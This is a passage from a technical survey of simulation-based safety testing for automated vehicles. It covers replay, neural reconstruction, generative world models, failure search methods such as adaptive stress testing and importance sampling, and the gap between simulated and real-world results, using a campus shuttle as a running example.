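Fleets of test cars record real streets in detail, and the simplest way to use these recordings is log replay. The simulator moves every road user except the car being tested exactly as they moved in the recording. nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a simulator for testing planners, supports log replay and can also replace the recorded drivers with simple models that react to the car being tested.

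NAVSIM is more limited still. *SimWAM* (2026) describes it as "non-reactive pseudo-simulation". The driving software receives recorded images and plans the next few seconds, and NAVSIM then calculates whether that path would have caused a collision. This takes very little computing and uses real images, but the software never receives an image from a position it has chosen, so NAVSIM can't show one error leading to the next.

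Replay requires no artists, and the traffic behaves like real traffic until the vehicle does something the original driver didn't. Suppose the original driver drove straight on, but the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian the engineers have added. A recorded car behind the shuttle keeps its speed and runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. The monitor then reports a collision from which the engineers can learn little about the shuttle. A test against recorded traffic is therefore an open-loop test under the EU definitions.

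Neural reconstruction supplies new camera images, which replayed positions don't. In Gaussian splatting, currently its most common form, a program represents a street as a huge number of small, blurred blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. It chooses these values so that pictures drawn from the blobs match the recorded ones, and can then draw the street from a new viewpoint. *Instant NuRec* (2026), from NVIDIA, separates the reconstruction into a fixed layer for roads and buildings, a moving layer for vehicles and people, and a distant sky. Because the moving objects are separate, engineers can edit them individually.

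A reconstruction contains only what the cameras recorded. If they passed the left side of a parked van, there are no images of its right side, and a simulated vehicle that drives round the van will be shown smears or gaps. *RECAST* (2026) addresses this for vehicles by generating complete models from the recorded images, and notes that the visual errors can otherwise interfere with the planner under test. In some of its AlpaSim tests, NVIDIA counts a collision only if the vehicle is within 4 m of the original car's path. This avoids blaming the software for collisions caused by bad images, but also excludes crashes that follow a large swerve.

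The limit is less serious for the shuttle, which brakes in a straight line and so stays on the recorded path. Pedestrians are the problem for the shuttle, because engineers can't ask children to run out in front of a recording car and have to add them to the scene instead. Reconstruction also handles the moving limbs of a walking person poorly.

Earlier reconstruction methods took hours of computing and careful manual adjustment for each recording. *Instant NuRec* reconstructs 10 to 20 seconds of driving in about 1.5 seconds. Smaller teams can also use the technique. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns camera recordings into CARLA scenarios on a single workstation, though it does not yet reconstruct moving objects.

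### Generated worlds

In the newest method, a neural network generates the pictures. A generative world model learns from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, and produces new frames in response to the vehicle's actions. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model starts from one real picture and a text prompt, such as a description of the weather. At each step it also receives its own recent frames and a simple drawing of the scene, in which lines mark the lanes and boxes mark the road users. AlpaSim supplies the drawing, so it still has a record of where each road user should be.

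Such a model can produce far more variation than a reconstruction can. Waymo (2026) generates camera images and lidar data with a world model that it adapted from Google DeepMind's general-purpose Genie 3. Its engineers can change the vehicle's actions, the layout of the scene or the text prompt. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. The costumed pedestrian is a useful test for a detector that may fail on unusual clothing, but an engineer still has to think of including that costume.

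The vehicle can also leave the recorded path. NVIDIA drove the same routes through its reconstructed and generated worlds and compared the videos with real ones. The two were about equally realistic close to the original path, but further away the reconstruction deteriorated rapidly, while the generated video changed much less. However, if the shuttle turns into an alley that no camera recorded, the model will generate a plausible alley that may not match the real one.

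This can make the monitor count errors that the simulator caused. Suppose the simulator places a box for a pedestrian 17 m ahead, and the model draws a figure so faint that a person would hardly notice it. The detector misses the figure, and the monitor counts an error. Objects without a box cause the opposite problem. When NVIDIA's researchers pasted an unusual object into the first picture, the model often drew it badly, because the picture and the drawing of the scene contradicted each other. They trained a second version to cope with missing boxes, but the framework still has no stored position for an object without a box, so a monitor can't measure the distance to it.

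OmniDreams also generates frames in batches. The version with four cameras produces 16 frames at once, which cover 0.53 s, and the paths of all road users must be fixed before each batch begins. NVIDIA therefore let the driving software revise its plan only once every 0.53 s in these tests. Under the same restriction, if the pedestrian appeared just after a batch began, the shuttle would travel up to 5.3 m before it could respond. It has only 5 m to spare, so it would hit the pedestrian in simulation even with a perfect detector.

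Some models cannot respond even this often. *ZYT-World* (2026) compares several models and lists GAIA-2, from the British driverless-car company Wayve, as generating a whole clip at a time. *X-World* (2026), by contrast, describes a model that works in batches and is meant for closed-loop tests. *ZYT-World* also requires the generated pictures to match the real cameras in number, position and resolution, because a mismatch could cause detection errors that would not occur on the road.

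Picture quality declines during a run because the model builds each batch on its own earlier output. NVIDIA measured the decline with a score for the statistical difference between generated and real video, where lower is better. In a 20-second run, the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. Most of the shuttle's encounters would end before the decline mattered much.

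Generating the camera frames takes a lot of computing. One NVIDIA GB300 processor generates 68 frames a second for a single camera but only about 12 for four cameras, which is less than half real-time speed. At that rate, 3 million encounters of ten seconds each would take one processor more than two years, or a hundred processors eight or nine days. A large company could afford that, but most university groups could not. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* acknowledges that reconstruction needs much less computing.

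### Simulators in use

Simulation frameworks increasingly combine these methods. OmniDreams can repair the flawed images that a reconstruction produces away from the recorded path. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced that CARLA would work with NVIDIA's reconstructions and with a model that restyles CARLA's images according to a text prompt. A team can then vary the buildings, vehicles and weather while keeping CARLA's exact control over positions.

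CARLA is the most common simulator in the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed. AlpaSim is a newer open-source alternative for closed-loop tests, and NVIDIA provides more than 900 reconstructed scenes for it. NVIDIA also made its reconstruction software open source in October 2026, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). AWSIM is an official simulator for Autoware, an open-source driving system. *DMAVA* (2026) describes AWSIM as designed mainly for one vehicle at a time.

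Vehicle manufacturers often need several tools. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) distinguishes them by purpose: CarMaker has a very accurate vehicle model, Virtual Test Drive and CARLA offer detailed sensors and scenery, openPASS focuses on scenario-based safety tests, and SUMO simulates traffic across large areas. For the shuttle, a team might use CarMaker for braking and CARLA for images, but it would then face the timing problems of co-simulation.

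Driverless-car companies rely heavily on their own simulators. Waymo reports billions of miles of simulated driving, and *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Wayve's GAIA models as neural simulators for its vehicles. Outsiders can't run either company's simulators, so they depend on what the companies publish.

A simulator's developer can also stop supporting it. In 2022, LG Electronics stopped developing SVL, a simulator that many research groups had used. A team that built its safety evidence on such a tool has to take over its maintenance or repeat the tests in another simulator.

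### Describing a range of situations

Tests are easier to move between simulators if their scenarios are written in a common language, such as OpenSCENARIO, a widely used standard from the industry body ASAM. ASAM's *6.1 Architecture* separates the design of a scenario from its execution, so one person can write the scenario and another can build the software that runs it. In OpenSCENARIO's XML version, a scenario consists largely of actions and the conditions that trigger them. The shuttle's scenario might contain the instruction "when the shuttle is 20 m away, the pedestrian steps into the road".

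The choice of trigger affects the difficulty of the test. Suppose the shuttle starts 70 m away and the pedestrian steps out after 5 s. At 10 m/s the shuttle is then 20 m away, but a more cautious version that approaches at 8 m/s is 30 m away and has an easier task. If the pedestrian instead steps out when the shuttle is 20 m away, both versions are tested at the same distance.

To describe many concrete scenarios at once, engineers can attach ranges or probabilities to the values. OpenSCENARIO allows this, and Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, was designed for it. In words, a Scenic program for the shuttle might read:

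> A van is parked somewhere along the kerb. A pedestrian stands up to 2 m beyond its front end. The shuttle approaches at any speed from 5 to 10 m/s. When the shuttle is 10 to 30 m away, the pedestrian steps out at a speed drawn from a bell curve centred on 1.4 m/s. In one run in ten, the sun is low. At the start, the van must hide the pedestrian from the shuttle's camera.

For each run, Scenic draws a value for everything the program leaves unspecified. The last sentence is a requirement, and if a draw doesn't meet it, Scenic discards the draw and draws again.

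Requirements can also remove runs that no shuttle could pass. Suppose the shuttle's speed is drawn uniformly from 1 to 10 m/s, and the pedestrian appears at a distance drawn uniformly from 1 to 30 m ahead and then stands still. In about 19 per cent of draws, the pedestrian is too close for the shuttle to stop in time, even if the detector misses nothing. Engineers can exclude these draws, but they then learn nothing about how much the shuttle slows down before an unavoidable impact.

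The engineers' choice of probabilities strongly affects the results. Suppose a shuttle travels at 10 m/s and always misses the first three frames, so it needs 18 m to stop. If pedestrians are equally likely to appear anywhere from 10 to 30 m ahead, it hits 40 per cent of them, but if the range is 15 to 30 m, it hits 20 per cent. To choose between these ranges, the engineers would have to measure the distance at which people on the campus step out in front of vehicles.

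## Finding failures in simulation and estimating their probability

Once the probabilities are chosen, engineers can draw encounters at random and simulate them, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. If the shuttle's detector misses each frame with probability 0.1, independently of the others, six misses in a row happen once in a million encounters, so nearly all the computing time is used on encounters that end safely. Engineers therefore often use a program that steers the simulation towards failures by choosing the disturbances, meaning whatever the test varies, such as wind, other drivers' behaviour or errors in perception.

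Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks for such a program. In the table, *x* is a sequence of disturbances and *p*(*x*) is its probability in real use. For the shuttle, *x* records which of the first ten frames the detector misses.

| Task | What the program looks for | Answer for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any *x* that makes the system break its specification | For example, ten misses |
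| Most-likely-failure search | The *x* with the highest *p*(*x*) among those that cause a failure | Six misses, then four detections |
| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of every *x* that causes a failure | One in a million |

Six misses followed by four detections is about 6,600 times as probable as ten misses, so engineers would usually want to fix that failure first. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook listed for release in November, covers finding failures and estimating their probability in one framework with reachability analysis and runtime monitoring.

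### Searching with a score

The search program generates a disturbance sequence, the simulator runs it, and the monitor returns a score, often the robustness value. The program uses the score to choose the next sequence and repeats the process until it finds a failure or runs out of time.

The score greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the program starts with a run in which the detector misses nothing, changes one of the ten frames at random, and keeps the change only if the shuttle stops closer to the pedestrian. Missing the first frame reduces the margin from 5 m to 4 m, so the program keeps that change. The next change it keeps is a miss in the second frame, then the third, and so on. Each step takes ten runs on average, so the program finds a collision after about 60 runs instead of a million. If the monitor reported only "pass" or "fail", the first five misses would not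 change the result, so the program would not keep them.

To find the most likely failure, engineers change what the score measures once a run fails. Corso and colleagues describe a score that measures the safety margin until a failure occurs, then switches to measuring the probability of the sequence.

The program needs only to read the score and control the disturbances, so it treats the system under test as a black box. It can therefore test networks far too large for a verifier, but unlike a verifier it can't prove that no failure exists.

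### Bayesian optimisation

When each simulation is slow and only a few parameters vary, engineers often use Bayesian optimisation. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a program that plans a car's path past a slower vehicle on a straight two-lane highway. They varied both vehicles' speeds and the initial gap between them, and scored each run by how far the car moved sideways, where more than 3.5 m meant it had left the road.

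The method began with 15 runs spread across the parameter ranges. It then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score, with a standard deviation, for every untested combination of parameters. The model assumes that similar parameters give similar scores, so the standard deviation is smallest near earlier runs. A rule called an acquisition function picked the next combination to simulate, and the program refitted the model after each run.

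Different rules can select different combinations to test next. Suppose the worst run so far reached 3.0 m. Combination A, close to that run, has a predicted score of 2.9 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Combination B, in an unexplored region, has a predicted score of 2.0 m with a standard deviation of 1.0 m. A rule called probability of improvement selects A, because A has a 31 per cent chance of exceeding 3.0 m and B only 16 per cent. But B is about 50 times as likely as A to exceed 3.5 m, the threshold for failure. Thompson sampling draws one random curve from the model and tests the combination where that curve is highest. If the two predictions are independent, it selects B over A about one time in five.

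Awasthi and colleagues first ran all 1,331 combinations on a grid. The car left the road in 56 of them, and in another 52 the planner couldn't compute a path. Bayesian optimisation with Thompson sampling found both kinds of failure in fewer than 100 runs on average. When the search used probability of improvement instead of Thompson sampling, with the same score, 5 of 10 searches failed to find both kinds within 150 runs. They then added the car's position in its lane, the wind and the road's friction, which increased the grid to 19,800 combinations. One search needed 472 runs to find the planner failure, but alternating between two scores made the searches more reliable.

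The full grid is a weak baseline, though. Failures made up 8 per cent of the smaller grid and 35 per cent of the larger one. Running the combinations in random order would reveal both kinds of failure after about 36 runs on average in the smaller grid and 28 in the larger. Bayesian optimisation should have a real advantage when failures are much rarer, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Adaptive stress testing

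Disturbances that change at every moment are harder to search, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Adaptive stress testing builds each sequence one step at a time using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X with this method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend.

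The program receives three kinds of reward:

- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability;
- at the end, a large bonus if the aircraft nearly collided;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the closest distance between them.

The rewards for the steps add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For the shuttle, six misses and four detections total −14.2, while ten misses total −23.0, so the program would select the collision with six misses, which is more likely.

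The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state Lee and colleagues couldn't access, so they couldn't save a promising moment and restart from it. Instead, they controlled the seeds, which are the starting numbers for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to any moment by replaying the seeds that had led there.

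It organised the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search. At each moment it had visited before, the program either tried a new seed or chose the known one with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the average reward of the runs that used that seed, *n* is the number of those runs, *N* is the number of visits to that moment, and *c* sets how much the program explores. The second term favours seeds that few runs have tried. Once the program reached a new moment, it added it to the tree and drew the rest of the encounter at random.

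Lee and colleagues took the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters from a model based on US radar data. They assumed perfect sensors and pilots who obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an advisory. The researchers counted a near mid-air collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

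The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 runs each. Monte Carlo simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. Several two-aircraft cases arose because the aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilots responded, so the one told to climb was by then below the other. In some three-aircraft cases, conflicting messages between the aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

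Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. They ran both in parallel and rewarded the search when only one failed. In 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 the other way round. These counts come from a search for failures, so they don't show how much safer ACAS X is. Lee and colleagues instead cite large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent.

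Until recently, researchers had mostly tried such methods on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two of these methods to a commercial planner for driverless trucks. A vehicle merged into the truck's lane while the search added errors to the position the truck perceived.

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Computing cost per collision |
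|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Diffusion-based failure sampling starts with random error sequences, keeps the 30 per cent that came closest to a collision, trains a generative model to produce more like them, and repeats the process. It found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and much more probable under the assumed error model. Adaptive stress testing is prone to repeating one pattern of errors, so its 94.6 per cent may represent only a few distinct problems. Neither method's percentage is a failure rate in service, because both methods deliberately seek collisions.

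Warner and colleagues assumed sensor errors as large as a specification might allow, rather than measuring those of a real sensor. They argued that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument has a gap because the model scores the error at each step separately. A small error that persists for several seconds could mislead a planner more than larger errors that average out.

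### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of failure from simulations that deliberately produce collisions more often than they would occur in reality. Engineers draw disturbances from an altered distribution *q*(*x*), in which failures are common. They then weight each failed run by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the real distribution of disturbances, to correct for the oversampling. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

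Estimating a small probability *p* by plain sampling gives a relative error of about 1/√(*np*) after *n* runs. For an error of 10 per cent, *np* must be 100, so a probability of one in a million requires 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, they would take one computer about 32 years.

Now suppose the engineers raise the shuttle's miss rate in the first six frames from 0.1 to 0.5. The detector then misses all six in one run out of 64. Each miss is five times as common as it should be, so each of these runs gets a weight of 0.2<sup>6</sup>, or 0.000064. The average weight is 0.000064/64, which is one in a million, the correct answer. About 6,300 runs, which take 17.5 hours, give an error of 10 per cent. Other miss rates give the same estimate with different amounts of work:

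| Miss rate in simulation | Six misses occur once in | Weight of each collision | Runs needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 runs | 1 | 100 million |
| 0.3 | 1,372 runs | 0.0014 | 137,000 |
| 0.5 | 64 runs | 0.000064 | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 runs | 0.0000019 | 88 |

A simulated miss rate of 0.9 looks best only if we assume that missed frames are the sole cause of collisions. In real use, the detector detects the pedestrian in all six frames in 53 per cent of encounters, but at a simulated miss rate of 0.9 this happens in one run in a million. If the brake software had a fault that appeared only when the pedestrian was detected in every frame, 88 runs would almost certainly not reveal it, and nothing in the results would show that the estimate was too low.

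*Adaptive* importance sampling, which adjusts *q* as it goes, can fail in the same way. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where one existing method missed the third and gave a biased estimate. The paper proposes using a distribution that still places some samples far from the failures already found. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses a different weakness by giving error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs.

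None of this corrects an error in *p* itself, and extra runs would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Suppose the real detector also misses 10 per cent of frames, but after one miss it has a 50 per cent chance of missing the next. The probability of six misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about one in 320, which is more than 3,000 times the estimate.

The engineers can correct the estimate without new simulations if they learn how misses cluster. Under the new model, each run with six misses gets a weight of (0.1 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>)/0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 0.2, and the average becomes 0.2/64, again one in 320. Measuring the clustering is harder and requires recordings of whole approaches.

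### From one pedestrian to traffic

In traffic, the weights multiply over every vehicle and every moment. If engineers make all the drivers more dangerous throughout a journey, the weights vary enormously and a few runs dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by changing the behaviour of selected vehicles only at critical moments. They trained a neural network to learn how often a vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, using only the critical moments because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes.

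On a simulated two-lane highway, tests in altered traffic estimated the crash rate to a chosen precision after an average of 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, but the weighted crash rates agreed with those in ordinary traffic. Tests of a real car driving among simulated vehicles on two test tracks reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests.

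Feng and colleagues call the method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same result on average as their simulation of ordinary traffic. The result can be wrong if that simulation is wrong. They varied only road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather for later work.

Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. Engineers don't have to choose which probabilities to raise. For the shuttle, the steps could be the first miss, the second miss given the first, and so on up to six, each with probability 0.1. With independent runs at each step, about 32,000 runs would give an error of 10 per cent. That is five times as many as importance sampling needs with a miss rate of 0.5, but about 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review done with industry practitioners,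 reports that some of them already use similar techniques. They named scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system satisfies a formal specification. The program simulates a scenario many times, checks each run against the specification, and calculates a probability with a stated confidence. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs:

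*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, *n* is about 18,400. To measure a probability of one in a million to within 10 per cent, ε would have to be 10<sup>−7</sup>, and the formula would require 180 trillion runs. It has to cover every possible probability, so it is far too cautious for rare failures.

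Testers also have to repeat the work for each new route, even if the routes contain similar roads. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues simulated a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout separately, then combined the results to cover seven composite scenarios (*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, 2026).

The method has to carry two kinds of information from one piece to the next. One is how far the car has progressed towards breaking the specification. For example, if a rule forbids more than one near-stop, the method tracks the probability that the car has already made one. The other is the car's physical state, because a car that has just left a curve may enter an intersection more slowly than the cars in the separate intersection tests. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to the intersection tests that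 started in states similar to that of the arriving car.

Pomalapally and colleagues compared the methods on 28 combinations of scenario and specification, with 15 minutes of simulation time for each method. The compositional method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average. Its estimates differed from those of its own longer test by an average of 0.029, compared with 0.039 for the conventional method and its longer test. When they divided the 15 minutes among the four pieces, the compositional method's difference rose to 0.038, almost the same as the conventional method's. The main benefit therefore comes from reusing the same runs for many routes.

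Comparing each method with its own longer test can't reveal a constant bias, so it is more informative to compare the two longer tests directly. The two estimates usually agreed to within a few hundredths, but for one specification about sustained steering the compositional estimate was 0.43 and the conventional one 0.31. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this difference to a poor match between the states in which the car left one piece and those in which the separate tests of the next piece began. A difference that large matters little to a developer who wants quick feedback, but it would make the method useless for estimating a failure rate of one in a million.

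### Absurd and unavoidable crashes

Critics object that these searches produce crashes that would never happen or that no driver could avoid. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that pushing other road users to extremes, without considering what the tested vehicle can handle, gives "highly erroneous results". It also describes a set of tests with only 4 distinct scenarios. The other 48 differed from these only in objects irrelevant to the vehicle's driving.

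Lee and colleagues' results partly support the objection. In some of their near collisions, pilots first did the opposite of what the system advised, or suddenly flew at another aircraft as it was about to pass. The researchers considered such behaviour extremely unlikely, and less likely than their model predicted. Warner and colleagues classed four of their nine diffusion-based collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s². They attributed the other five to the planner.

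Engineers can reduce the problem by rewarding probable disturbances, if the probabilities are realistic. Sitorus and colleagues, who used adaptive stress testing on ships, also discouraged the other ships from making abrupt changes of course. Lee and colleagues ran a second system, TCAS, in the same encounters, which gives better evidence because a collision that TCAS avoided was clearly avoidable.

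The objection therefore rules out using the raw number of crashes to measure safety, but five planner failures are still worth fixing even if the search also found four unavoidable collisions. Any estimate of how often the shuttle will hit someone should also include unavoidable crashes, since they hurt people too.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure provides much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. Lee and colleagues say that when their search found no near collision, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because the runs are not a random sample of encounters. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure one can be when a search finds no failure.

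Engineers can measure how well a search finds failures they already know about, as Awasthi and colleagues did with their grid. If each search has a 50 per cent chance of missing a kind of failure, five independent searches will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. Engineers can infer little from this about kinds of failure that occupy a much smaller part of the parameter space.

Importance sampling can provide a bound because the engineers know the weight of every run. Suppose they add radar to the shuttle, repeat the 6,300 runs with a miss rate of 0.5, and see no collision. By the 3/*n* rule, collisions occur in at most about 1 in 2,100 of these altered encounters. A run with six misses has a weight of 0.000064, so the upper limit for collisions that follow six misses is about 3 in 100 million real encounters. But a run with no misses has a weight of 1.8<sup>6</sup>, or 34, so the upper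 limit for collisions that follow no misses is 1.6 per cent. Plain sampling would have given a limit of 0.05 per cent with the same number of runs. Importance sampling therefore gives the engineers stronger evidence about the failure they were looking for, but weaker evidence about failures they didn't expect.

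## Whether simulated results hold in the real world

The limit of 3 collisions in 100 million encounters applies to a simulated shuttle. Whether it also applies on the campus depends on the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two errors the gap can cause. If the simulator is easier than reality, the tests miss failures that would occur on the road, and the team gains false confidence. If the simulator produces failures that don't happen to the real vehicle, the team gets false alarms and may spend time repairing software that works.

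### Counting both errors

Suppose a team runs 1,000 scenarios in its simulator and repeats every one on a test track with a foam dummy:

| | Stops on the track | Hits the dummy on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in simulation | 960 | 15 |
| Hits the pedestrian in simulation | 20 | 5 |

The simulator and the track agreed in 965 of 1,000 cases. But the simulator missed 15 of the 20 real collisions, and 20 of the 25 collisions it predicted were false alarms. A simulator that always reported a safe stop would have agreed with the track in 980 cases. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish the whole table of results and to separate routine scenarios from those near the boundary between pass and fail.

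Few teams could run 1,000 track tests, so most would have to choose which simulated runs to repeat. Repeating only the failures would expose the false alarms but miss all 15 dangerous cases, which passed in simulation. To find those, the team has to repeat a random sample of passes. By the 3/*n* rule, if 300 repeated passes produce no collision, the team can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the passes are false.

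The same inaccuracy can matter a great deal in one set of tests and not at all in another. Suppose the simulated shuttle always stops after 14.5 m, but the real one needs 15 m. If pedestrians are equally likely to appear anywhere from 10 to 30 m ahead, the simulation will wrongly show the shuttle stopping in time for those between 14.5 and 15 m, or 2.5 per cent of runs. If they all appear at least 20 m ahead, the result will always be correct. The team could remove the false passes by counting a run as a pass only if the simulated shuttle stops at least half a metre short of the pedestrian. But with an accurate simulator, this rule would fail some runs in which the real shuttle would stop in time.

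### Fidelity, realism and other related terms

Fidelity, one of several terms that overlap with the reality gap, is how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real thing. A simulator can have a high-fidelity model of the shuttle's brakes and a crude model of its camera, so calling the simulator "high-fidelity" means little without naming the property.

Realism is a looser resemblance to real scenes or behaviour. A generated alley can be realistic without matching the alley on the campus. People are poor judges of whether an image is realistic enough for a neural network, because two images that look alike to a person can produce different responses inside the network.

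Domain shift is a difference between two collections of data, such as the images used to train a detector and those it processes in use. It can occur without a simulator, for instance when a detector trained on summer images is used in winter. Non-determinism is also distinct from the reality gap, since repeated tests of a real vehicle can have different outcomes too.

### What researchers have measured

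Lambertenghi and colleagues screened 4,195 publications for their October 2026 review and kept 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. Of these, 103 only try to reduce the gap, 56 only measure it, and 76 do both. Perception is the most common subject, with 84 studies devoted to it alone, followed by scenario realism with 51. The most common way of reducing the gap, used in 56 studies, is to put real equipment into the test, such as a real car among simulated traffic. Another 41 generate or alter the simulated content to make it more realistic.

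Most of the studies include some evaluation. In 132, the researchers compare simulation with reality directly, and in 130 they assess how well a driving system or one of its parts performs. Sixteen have no substantive evaluation, and 15 of those propose a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality without testing whether it works.

The measurements fall into four main groups, and a study can use more than one:

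| What the researchers measured | Examples | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | Detection accuracy, similarity of images | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | Speed, path | 96 |
| Vehicle motion | Acceleration, steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | Collisions, time to collision | 34 |

Only 61 studies, about a quarter, use measurements from at least two groups. Nine use at least three, and three use all four. Combining groups matters because a flaw in a simulated image affects a test's verdict only if it changes what the detector reports and that change alters whether the shuttle stops in time. Measurements of the images alone cannot show whether either happens. Even the 61 studies may not establish these links, since researchers can measure images and collisions in the same experiment without finding out whether one affects the other.

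Only eight of the 235 studies report pass rates or how often the driving system had to disengage. Lambertenghi and colleagues don't explain why so few do, but the narrow scope of many studies may be the reason. About four in five deal with a single aspect of the gap between simulation and reality, 89 test no driving software, and 91 report no physical equipment. Researchers who compare simulated lidar data with recordings, for example, have no vehicle whose braking they could measure. Their work is useful to people who build lidar models, but a safety engineer can't learn from it how often simulated verdicts are wrong.

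The review covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out companies' internal comparisons and most industrial reports. Outsiders would also struggle to check the results of 188 of the studies, which make no code or data public.

### Experiments in which tests disagree

The most direct experiment is to run the same test on a simulated car and a physical one. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella did this in *Mind the Gap!* (2023) with a small-scale car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of that car. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite it as evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle. Small cars are affordable and can crash safely, but their results do not necessarily apply to full-size vehicles. Fremont and colleagues (2020) used a full-size car. They specified scenarios in simulation, ran matching ones on the real car, compared the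 two paths point by point and recorded collisions.

These experiments are strong evidence that a simulated failure needs to be confirmed on a physical vehicle. They can't provide an error rate for the shuttle, because the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality depends on the vehicle, the simulator and the scenarios.

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg and colleagues repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two industry-grade simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues list this among the studies showing that simulators can produce results for the same system that differ from each other and from reality. Conflicting results are a useful warning because they mean at least one of the simulators is wrong.

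Agreement between simulators is harder to interpret than disagreement. Suppose each of two simulators wrongly passes 10 per cent of dangerous scenarios. If their errors are independent, both wrongly pass only 1 per cent. If their errors come from the same unrealistic model of how pedestrians walk, both wrongly pass the full 10 per cent, and the second simulator catches nothing the first missed. Some researchers have combined simulators and reported benefits, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this does not show that agreement predicts physical results.

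Different inputs can cause failures in open-loop and closed-loop tests, as Haq and colleagues found in case studies of driving networks. Suppose an open-loop test on recorded images allows a steering network an error of 1 degree per frame. A network that always points the shuttle half a degree too far left passes, but on the road the shuttle drifts 87 cm sideways over 100 m if nothing corrects the error. Another network errs by 2 degrees, alternately left and right, and fails on every frame. On the road, the shuttle travels 1 m between frames, so each error moves it about 3.5 cm sideways and the next one brings it back.

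The open-loop test uses recorded real images, so there is no gap between its images and reality, yet its results are still wrong for both networks. More realistic images alone therefore can't make a test predict what happens on the road.

Finally, a simulator can give different results when the same scenario is run again. Amini, Naseri and Nejati studied such "flaky" simulators in a 2024 paper. Flakiness can easily be mistaken for a reality gap. Suppose the shuttle fails a scenario in 30 per cent of runs, both in simulation and on the track. The simulator reproduces the failure rate exactly, but if the team makes one run of each, the two results match only 58 per cent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²).

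The team should therefore compare failure rates over many simulated and track runs, which takes a lot of track time. With only 20 runs of each, and a true failure rate of 30 per cent in both, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 28 percentage points. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must measure how much the results of random models vary, and must be able to repeat any run exactly. Exact repetition helps engineers trace a fault, but repeating one run doesn't show how often the system fails.

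### Verifying the simulator

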